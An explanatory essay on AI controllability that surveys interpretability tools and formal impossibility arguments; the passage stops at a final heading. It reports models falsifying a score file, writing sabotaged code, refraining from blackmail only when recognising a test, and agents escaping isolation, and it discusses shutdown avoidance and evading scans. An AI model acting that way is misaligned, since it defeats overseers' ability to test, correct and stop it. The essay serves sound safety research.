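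But much of our control over organisations depends on their being made up of people. Employees have consciences and report their bosses. They fear prison, which gives L a clear meaning, whereas nobody knows whether a threat to delete a model would deter it from anything. Organisations also act slowly enough for courts and newspapers to respond, and nobody can duplicate one overnight. Auditing works because the auditor is independent, and a second copy of the same model is not.

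Other differences favour AI developers, who can rerun, inspect and retrain a model in ways that employers can't with staff. Pope says AI is "ultimately a lot easier to control than people are", and he has defended this view at length with the researcher Nora Belrose.

The comparisons lead to different expectations about control, and each one fits frontier AI badly somewhere.

| Comparison | What it predicts about control | Where it fits badly |
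|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Training for a goal doesn't guarantee a system that has it | Selection acts on genes, while training changes what produces the behaviour |
| A person's upbringing | Learned values tend to last, including unintended ones | Parents can't redesign a child's reward system, but developers choose the rewards |
| Breeding | Practical control is possible without understanding, though some bites remain | Breeders were cleverer than their animals, which couldn't recognise a test |
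| Introduced species | A mistake is far cheaper to fix before release than after it | Models don't breed, and they need costly hardware |
| Gorillas and humans | The weaker side survives at the stronger side's discretion | Gorillas didn't design or test humans |
| Companies and states | Outside checks give partial control, with expensive failures | Organisations consist of people, act slowly and are hard to copy |

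## What developers learn by looking inside a model

AI developers can record every number a model computes while it works, which puts them in a better position than fox breeders or company shareholders, who can't see what the fox or the manager is thinking. If interpretability researchers could fully explain those numbers, it would be much harder for a model to pass an inspection just by recognising that it was being inspected, because the developers would see that recognition too.

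### More concepts than neurons

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates from its weights and a particular text, so they change with every word. The model calculates them in stages called layers. Each layer contains neurons, which produce one number each and are the obvious place to start looking.

Studying individual neurons worked well for models that classify pictures. Between 2014 and 2020, as Amodei recounts, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. They could also see how these were connected, with the car neuron combining signs of wheels underneath with other visual signals. When Anthropic's researchers studied language models the same way in 2021, a few neurons made sense, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

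They concluded that the cause was superposition. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons are enough to hold three concepts:

rabbit = (1, 0)
tax = (−0.5, 0.87)
Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later part of the model multiplies the activations by that concept's pattern, number by number, and adds up the results, ignoring any total below zero. If a text mentions only rabbits, the activations are (1, 0), and the totals are 1 for rabbit and −0.5 for each of the others, so the model correctly detects only rabbit. If the text mentions rabbits and tax, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The totals are then about 0.5 for rabbit, 0.5 for tax and −1 for Tuesday, so the model still detects the right concepts, but with a weaker signal. If the text mentions all three, the patterns cancel out and the model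 detects nothing.

Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at the same time, which is usually the case because most texts involve only a small share of the concepts a model represents. But a researcher who looked only at the first neuron would see it react to rabbits, tax and Tuesdays, and could not tell what it was for. Real models have thousands of neurons in a layer, enough for an enormous number of patterns that barely interfere with each other.

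### Pulling the concepts apart

To separate the patterns, researchers borrowed a technique from signal processing called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that they train on the first one's activations. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the standard version calculates

f = max(0, Wx + b)
x̂ = Vf + c

where f is a much longer list than x, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from it. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following as small as possible:

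|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of the entries in f)

The squared term penalises a bad copy, the other term penalises using many entries of f at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the rabbit example, x would have two entries and f at least three, and with luck one entry of f would come to represent rabbits.

Researchers call each entry of f a feature. To find out what a feature stands for, they collect the passages that activate it most and look for what these passages have in common, or get an AI model to do so. Amodei's examples include a feature for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent.

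Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If that guess is right, the 30 million features are at most 3% of the total.

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't just correlated with it.

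It is much less clear that most features match concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a test on artificial data built from known features, against which the results could be checked. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct data fairly well without finding most of the true features. Nobody has a list of Claude's true features to check against, so nobody knows how many of the 30 million features match concepts it uses.

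### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. For that, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of features that act on each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way of finding them, which works roughly like this:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of features that imitate what the neurons do.
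2. Run one prompt through it. Wherever the replacement differs from the original, add a correction that makes the numbers match but explains nothing.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drop the small contributions.
4. Group features with related meanings, and draw the result as a diagram.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap some of the groups, and see whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

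Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a replacement with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have seen a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending.

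In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which combines with the Texas features to produce "Austin". A shortcut also runs alongside these two steps.

The researchers then interfered with the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

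The same method showed that the model does some planning. When asked for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" at the line break, before writing the second line. Suppressing those features changed how the second line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they looked at.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues, developers with some of the best tools in the field, estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into a small commercial model's answers for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they write, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another.

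### A model with a planted flaw

The tools that show how a model reaches the answer "Austin" are of little use for safety unless they can also find faults worth fixing. Anthropic tested whether they could in an experiment published in March 2025. A red team gave a model a hidden aim, and blue teams had to discover it.

The aim concerned reward models, the programs that often score answers during training in place of a person. The red team trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases. It also began exploiting biases they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever would supposedly get a high score from reward models.

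Four blue teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the aim.

The experiment doesn't separate the value of access to the model's weights from the value of access to its training data. The winning teams also had the training documents, which described the biases openly, and an ordinary search of those documents by meaning proved a good way to find the clues. Four teams are also too few to settle much.

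The result is still encouraging for developers, who have both for their own models. Outside auditors are often in the position of the team that failed. The blue teams were also looking for one flaw that somebody had planted, whereas a developer checking a new model doesn't know how many flaws it has, if any.

### Amodei's forecast and its critics

Amodei wants developers to scan a model for problems, treat them with more training, and scan again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. In April 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic also set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

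He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the full scanner would probably come years after the systems he most wanted to scan. He hoped that chip export controls would give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China and that they could use some of it to work on interpretability, but even two years would not cover the gap between 2027 and 2030.

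A month later, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the approach itself, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through particular neurons and circuits. They argue that a model is a complex system, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, the model could presumably be far smaller.

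This argument works against a short explanation of a whole model, but a developer rarely needs one. The Dallas diagram is short because it covers only one answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing about edge cases, because any summary leaves out rare exceptions, and an AI system is most likely to do something dangerous in a rare situation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns from interpretability research so far as "roughly nonexistent", pointing to results that held up poorly. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, looked persuasive until a 2020 paper showed that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2021 researchers found a pattern in what activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but it disappeared when they switched to a different collection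 of text. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model did one task, but the explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

They support some ways of looking inside models, and prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has helped develop ways of changing those patterns, for example to make a model more honest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much detail an explanation needs.

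The most damaging results for sparse autoencoders came from people who had worked hard on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. They compared them with linear probes, which are about as simple as a detector can be:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

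Here the x's are the model's activations, and training on labelled examples sets the w's and b so that harmful requests get high scores. The probes did better than sparse autoencoders and needed little computation, so in March 2025 the team gave further basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

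If the features really were the model's own concepts, we would expect them to help with tasks like these. An autoencoder might still find a problem that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe can find only what somebody has already collected examples of. Finding unexpected problems may be the more important job for a new model.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written in May 2025, he argues that it isn't a reliable way to make them, at least for AI far beyond human ability. He agrees that a deceptive system could fake its internal activity less easily than it could tell developers what they wanted to hear. But superposition and errors in their tools can cause researchers to miss things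 even if the system isn't hiding anything.

He would still use interpretability alongside other checks, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose that behavioural tests miss a deceptive model one time in ten, and an internal check misses it one time in five. If the misses are independent, both checks fail together in only

1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50

of cases. If the same models tend to fool both, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, which allows one failure in a thousand. Combining two mediocre checks helps a lot without getting close to that.

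Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained in December that his team now instead chooses tasks that stand in for a real safety goal and checks on current models whether a method helps. He drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. In that work, simply pushing the activations in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

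DeepMind hasn't abandoned the older tools. The same month, it released Gemma Scope 2, which VandeHei and Allen describe as the largest open set of interpretability tools. The company calls it a microscope and wants researchers to use it to look for differences between a model's written reasoning and its internal state. Releasing it freely makes sense even if DeepMind's own team has other priorities, since outsiders rarely get to look inside a frontier model.

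### Words a model doesn't write

In 2025 Nanda thought reading a model's written reasoning was a more promising check than interpretability. Models' written reasoning has since become a less reliable guide to what they are doing, which makes a July 2026 result from Wes Gurnee and his colleagues at Anthropic more important. They describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

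They wanted to read words that a model is ready to use but hasn't written. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts, which removes effects peculiar to any one text. The result for each layer is a grid of numbers, J. If h is the list of activations at that layer, then

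word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

where U is the model's own table for turning its last activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The words with the highest scores are the ones that h makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-space, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model answered "6".

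The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without it, the model still writes fluently and answers multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning falls almost to zero. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, but still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked.

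Anthropic has also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it asked the model to improve a system's performance score. Instead of improving the system, the model typed false values into the file containing the score, and "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it did so. Researchers also tested a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. Its J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" even when its answer to an ordinary request looked normal.

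The most worrying example comes from a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before it wrote anything, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed those patterns and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. It had apparently refrained before partly because it recognised the test.

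Nanda offers a more mundane explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Suppressing a pattern may just stop the model from writing a word such as "fake", and whether it writes that word affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the model had never blackmailed anyone even in runs where it didn't mention a test. Either explanation gives developers less reason to trust a clean test result.

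Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and he plans to use the lens on Google's Gemini. But he expects it to miss important things and raise false alarms, and to be most useful for suggesting what auditors should investigate. The basic lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, for example. If a model splits numbers into digits, it may well have a pattern for twenty-two that the lens can't identify.

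Working memory is a good place to look for deception, since fooling an overseer usually takes several steps of reasoning. But a habit that training has reinforced often enough might not need working memory, just as producing fluent Spanish doesn't. The sabotaged model is some evidence against this worry, because training had given it a habit that was still visible in working memory. That evidence is limited, though, because the model was one of a small number with known flaws.

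So "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh a verdict on interpretability as of late 2026. Researchers have used it on a real model before release and learned something that the model's answers concealed. But it hasn't produced a tool that developers can trust when it finds nothing. In September 2026, months before the start of Anthropic's target year, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". According to VandeHei and Allen, he thinks auditors will need new techniques to keep up, including ones based on interpretability.

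### Whether control needs understanding

An explanation of an agent's behavior gives developers control only if somebody has it while they can still stop the agent. The written reasoning of the agent that knowingly went out of scope to attack Hugging Face is a very clear explanation, if it reflects what drove the agent, but the investigators read it only afterwards. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

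Control is also possible without much understanding. For example, a company can train a linear probe to recognise requests for help with making a nerve agent, and then block those requests. The engineers can measure how often the probe misses a dangerous request and how often it blocks a harmless one. Knowing those error rates can be enough for practical control of this one kind of misuse, even if the engineers don't know how the model represents chemistry or why the probe's numbers came out as they did.

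Looking inside a model isn't enough for full control, because measurements on known requests don't guarantee anything about a new one. Amodei made a similar point about models in general in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*: "They're not like code, where you can do formal verification." He compared a model to a person, saying that no quality engineer could certify that a person is incapable of some kind of bad behaviour.

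A guarantee based on understanding a model would have to cover nearly all of it, since the problem might be in whatever was left out. One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another replied that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. The suggestion is sound in principle, but nobody is close to understanding that much of a model.

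If developers train a model until a scan looks clean, they may remove the fault, or they may only teach the model to produce activations that the scan doesn't flag. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam and advises companies to be very hesitant about training on its results. He also advises against consulting it too often during one training run, because each correction reveals a little about what the exam contains. Using a scan to fix a model therefore makes the same scan less reliable for checking whether the fix worked.

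Gurnee and his colleagues tried a less direct method. They trained a model on what it would say if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its choices, but never on the task itself. Afterwards, the model behaved dishonestly less often in Anthropic's tests, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space while it worked. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the patterns for these words, so the patterns seem to have affected what the model did. The words' appearance alone would have been weak evidence of this, because the lens detects what a model is disposed to say, and the researchers had just trained it to say such things.

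## What full control means and whether it is possible

Developers can sometimes limit what a model does without being able to explain it, so control isn't the same as understanding. People also confuse control with prediction, alignment, corrigibility and containment.

Control, prediction, explanation, alignment, corrigibility and containment are different things. A woman who walks a dog on a two-metre lead controls how far it goes, even if she can't predict which way it will pull or explain why. An astronomer can predict and explain an eclipse but can't control it. A dog that wants to stay beside its owner is aligned with her and hardly needs the lead. A dog that comes when she calls is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, but it may bite someone before she calls. A fence contains the dog and protects people in the street, but the dog can still damage the owner's furniture.

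Someone controls an AI system if they can keep its behavior within chosen limits, by any method. It also matters who chooses the limits. If an agent does whatever its user types, the user controls it, and its developer may have very little control.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control more strictly, as fully predicting an AI's actions and also ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Developers can sometimes guarantee that a system meets a requirement without being able to predict its actions, as an example from Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, shows. A network takes a picture as input and produces a number for its confidence that the picture shows a cat. The number should lie between 0 and 1, but training alone doesn't prevent the network from producing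 1.3. Developers can guarantee the limit for every picture by adding a final step that turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below 0 into 0, but they still can't predict the number for a new picture.

### Four ways to stop a car

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is probably the best-known defender of the view that nobody can fully control advanced AI. His 2022 paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

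| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use a workout |

The most obedient of these cars is the most likely to get its passenger killed. Obedience is even worse when the person giving the orders means harm, since a perfectly obedient car would drive into a crowd if told to. But each step away from obedience gives the car more of the decision, and the passenger being driven to the gym has no control left. Yampolskiy writes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both," and concludes that people can only trade safety against control.

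This trade-off is less strict for developers than for passengers. A lift that won't move while its doors are open disobeys the person pressing the button, but it does exactly what its engineers intended. Similarly, a car that heads for the shoulder is following its developers' rule against stopping in a lane of moving traffic, so the developers lose nothing when it overrules the passenger.

The gym example is harder because no one can check a route against an instruction like "do what is good for the passenger". If developers can't say in advance what would violate the instruction, they have handed over that decision too.

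### One failure in 100,000

Full control allows no violations at all, while practical control allows a few small ones that people can correct. The difference looks negligible for a very reliable system, but it grows with use. Suppose an agent breaks one of its limits in 1 task out of 100,000, and that each failure is independent of the others. If p is the failure rate and n the number of tasks, then

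chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each task, the chance that it fails at least once in 100,000 tasks is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63%. For a million tasks, it is 99.995%. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If that many people each gave the agent one task a week, it would fail about 8,000 times a week.

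Testing can't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n tests all pass is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures, or 4.7 million with one. If each test takes an hour, running 3 million one after another takes 342 years. A thousand copies of the model working day and night could finish in 125 days, but at its recent pace OpenAI would release another model or two in that time.

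These figures also assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. They aren't if the model recognises tests, or if someone is searching for a jailbreak, because that person deliberately looks for the rare input that works.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that failures may not stay isolated. An agent that copies itself can spread a single fault to many systems, and competition may favour the behaviour that developers wanted to keep rare. Even if the agent never copies itself, all of a company's customers may be using the same weights. A fault triggered by a piece of news could appear in thousands of tasks on the same afternoon, even if the average rate over the year is still 1 in 100,000.

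How much a failure rate matters depends on how much damage each failure does. If about one task in 100,000 fails, and each failure is a mistaken $10 refund, a shop loses about $10 per 100,000 tasks on average, which few shops would notice. Airline passengers still die in accidents, but so rarely now that most people fly without much thought.

Yampolskiy quotes an old argument from the work of W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, that practical control is the best one can expect from any system that works by correcting errors. A thermostat turns on the heating only after the room has become too cold, so if it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no information to act on. It must allow small errors, but it still heats a house well because a room that is half a degree too cold does no harm. Yampolskiy would reply that some failures of advanced AI could end humanity,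 and that for those there is "no such thing as partial safety". If he is right that such failures are possible, an error rate that is acceptable for handling refunds would not be low enough to protect against them.

### An order that nobody can follow

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that explicit control is impossible:

1. An AI under full explicit control obeys every order.
2. "Disobey!" is an order.
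3. If the AI obeys it, it has disobeyed. If it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order.
4. So no AI obeys every order.

The proof is valid, but it has little to do with AI, because no agent of any kind could follow the order. Yampolskiy distinguishes it from impossible orders such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because here trying to comply is itself a violation. A developer can handle both in the same way, by having the system reply that the order is invalid. Full control requires a system to stay within its limits, and the developers only have to choose limits that don't contradict each other.

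Haider classes the same paradox as incompleteness and compares it to Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. But the theorem is about statements, and "Disobey!" is an order. The theorem is still relevant to safety, because a system might be perfectly safe even if a given set of axioms can't prove it, though engineers who want a proof can look for a design that has one.

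In a separate paper, Yampolskiy argues that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. If control requires such prediction, nobody can control a superintelligence.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will show "irreducible" behaviour, which roughly means that nobody can find out what it will do without running it.

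The last step in Yampolskiy's argument is weak, because a system can be unpredictable and still stay within known limits. Nobody can predict the moves of a modern chess program, but its opponent can be sure that every move will be legal, because separate software rejects illegal ones. Similarly, the only way to find out what some patterns in the Game of Life will do is to run them, but they always stay on the grid.

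The argument does work against limits on consequences. The requirement that a chess move be legal is a limit on actions, and a person can check it by looking at the move. "Don't make a move that loses me the game in the end" is a limit on consequences, and checking it requires knowing where the move leads, which a person can't know against a much better player. Similarly, if developers want a superintelligence to send no emails, its intelligence needn't stop them from checking whether it has complied, but it might stop them from checking whether anything bad will come of its advice.

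### Why no program can check every program

The best-known mathematical argument against full control starts with a result that Turing published in 1936. He proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what H outputs, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about this second program whichever answer it gave.

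Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply this to harm:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
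3. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it never gets that far.
4. So Harm's answer about the new program would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, and Turing proved that no program can do that. Harm therefore can't exist.

The proof does not depend on harm in particular. If the new program ended by printing the word "rabbit" instead, the same reasoning would show that no program can always tell whether another will print "rabbit". In 1953 Henry Rice proved the general version, which covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. As an example, Alfonseca and colleagues note that no general method can determine even whether a password checker accepts exactly one password.

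Rice's theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written. For example, it doesn't prevent anyone from checking whether a program is shorter than 100 lines. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also draws this distinction.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) describes an imaginary gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. If a program breaks the rule, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program until the safe opens. But if the safe stays closed for a thousand steps, that doesn't prove it will stay closed on the next one, and no method of proof works for every program that obeys the rule.

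One of his examples is a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have believed since the 18th century that there is no such number, and have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they haven't proved it. The program will pass any test that anyone has time to run, but to certify it as safe, the gatekeeper would first have to prove that no such number exists.

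Two other rules are harder to check: a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and a program must eventually answer every request. For both rules, the gatekeeper in general can prove neither that a program complies nor that it doesn't. Under the second rule, for example, a missing reply doesn't prove a violation, because the program may just be slow.

### Choosing a program that can be checked

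These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but a developer needs one that works for a particular system. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from finding the right answer for some programs. Engineers do so regularly. Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification of software that schedules trains. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification.

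Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", which are tiny machines that write as many symbols as they can before stopping. No general method can identify them all. In 2016 nobody knew which machines stop even among those with five internal states, because about 40 seemed to run forever and nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. The method may not get much further, because whether one of the six-state machines stops depends on an unsolved problem in arithmetic. But the general theorem didn't prevent people from solving the five-state machines case by case.

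Hard cases also seem to be rare unless someone creates them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran only eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while a test of 128 steps missed none at any length. He then wrote a program to defeat each of eight gatekeepers. Like Turing's program, each was designed to get the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and do the opposite. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for its entire time limit judged it correctly. A long test is therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about a program whose author, human or AI, knows how the test works.

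The theorem can still apply when we consider only one system. An agent with a command line can run any code it is given, and no method can decide, for every piece of code, whether the agent will do harm by running it. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. Developers can guarantee some limits without predicting what the code will do. For example, no program can send an email from a computer that has no connection to the outside. That guarantee holds only while the computer stays isolated, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way out of their isolation.

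A gatekeeper can also refuse everything it can't check. The Linux operating system has a tool that admits small add-on programs only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Such caution can exclude many safe designs. In Pérez-Acle's tests on very small machines, a simple list of recognisably safe designs never admitted an unsafe one, but it admitted only 72% of the safe machines with three states and 47% of those with five.

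Another reply to the theorems is that real computers have limited memory, whereas Turing's proof assumes that memory can grow without limit. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, one can therefore find out whether a program halts by running it for that long. But this is infeasible even for a few hundred bits, and Pérez-Acle proves that in the worst case a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program to the end. Melo and colleagues put the limit of what is feasible at around 2⁸⁰ possibilities.

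A language model is in some ways simpler than an arbitrary program. Melo and colleagues point out that a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of calculation and always stops, so in principle one could check it on every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, far too many to check. Mathematicians have looked for shortcuts, but Großmann notes that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that the time every known method needs can increase very rapidly as the network grows. A model that runs in a loop as an agent is also no longer guaranteed to stop, unless its developers limit the number of steps.

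Melo and colleagues propose building the guarantee into the system instead. A second program, which they call a judge, checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This doesn't require solving the halting problem, because both programs always stop. Provided that the judge approves the default, the combined system satisfies the judge on every input. They note that the same method can also guarantee bad behaviour, because it enforces whatever the judge approves.

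Some limits are easy to check reliably with code. "No refund above $500" takes one line, and the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can enforce it. A shop that applies this limit outside the model has full control over the size of its refunds, however strange the model is.

### Haider's other constraints and the off switch

Haider bases her case on five constraints: incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility, unverifiability and incomputability. She uses "incompleteness" to refer to the "Disobey!" paradox and the limits of formal proof, and "incomputability" to refer to the argument from the halting problem.

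Indeterminacy means that nobody can reduce morality to rules. Facts alone don't settle what one ought to do, and moral theories disagree about cases such as a self-driving car that can save a group of pedestrians only by endangering its passengers. This is a good reason to doubt that developers could ever guarantee that an AI will behave ethically. It isn't a reason to doubt that they could enforce more modest limits, since a bank can cap cash machine withdrawals without first settling whether only consequences matter in ethics.

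On unverifiability, Haider discusses an AI that will build a more powerful successor only if it can prove that the results will be good. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. So the first AI can't guarantee all the reasoning of a successor that uses the same rules or stronger ones. It could still prove specific facts about a successor, such as that it never deletes a certain file. People checking the successor from outside can use a different formal system, but any system they choose has the same limit.

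Incorrigibility raises the shutdown problem, which is that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if it is shut down first, and it estimates a 20% chance of shutdown. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it loses 1 point for disabling the switch, its expected score is 9, so it disables the switch.

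Rewarding the agent for being shut down doesn't obviously help. If shutdown were worth 12 points, the agent would try to get somebody to press the switch. Haider describes a proposal, discussed by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, to make the agent exactly indifferent to being shut down. Shutdown would then also be worth 10 points, so the agent would have no reason to give up a point to disable the switch. But if maintaining the switch meant losing even a hundredth of a point, the agent would let it break, and it might build helper agents that had no switch.

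This problem is real for an agent that scores every outcome and picks the best. The argument is that developers can't count on such an agent to cooperate with being shut down. They could still shut it down with a switch it can't reach, so they would need its cooperation most if it could reach the switch. Language models aren't built with a score for every outcome, so how far the problem applies to them depends on what training has produced.

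Haider gives up on full control but still recommends practical control. She wants researchers to stop looking for perfect containment and work on noticing and limiting bad behaviour, using monitoring, human oversight and formal verification where it helps.

### What sceptics can still say

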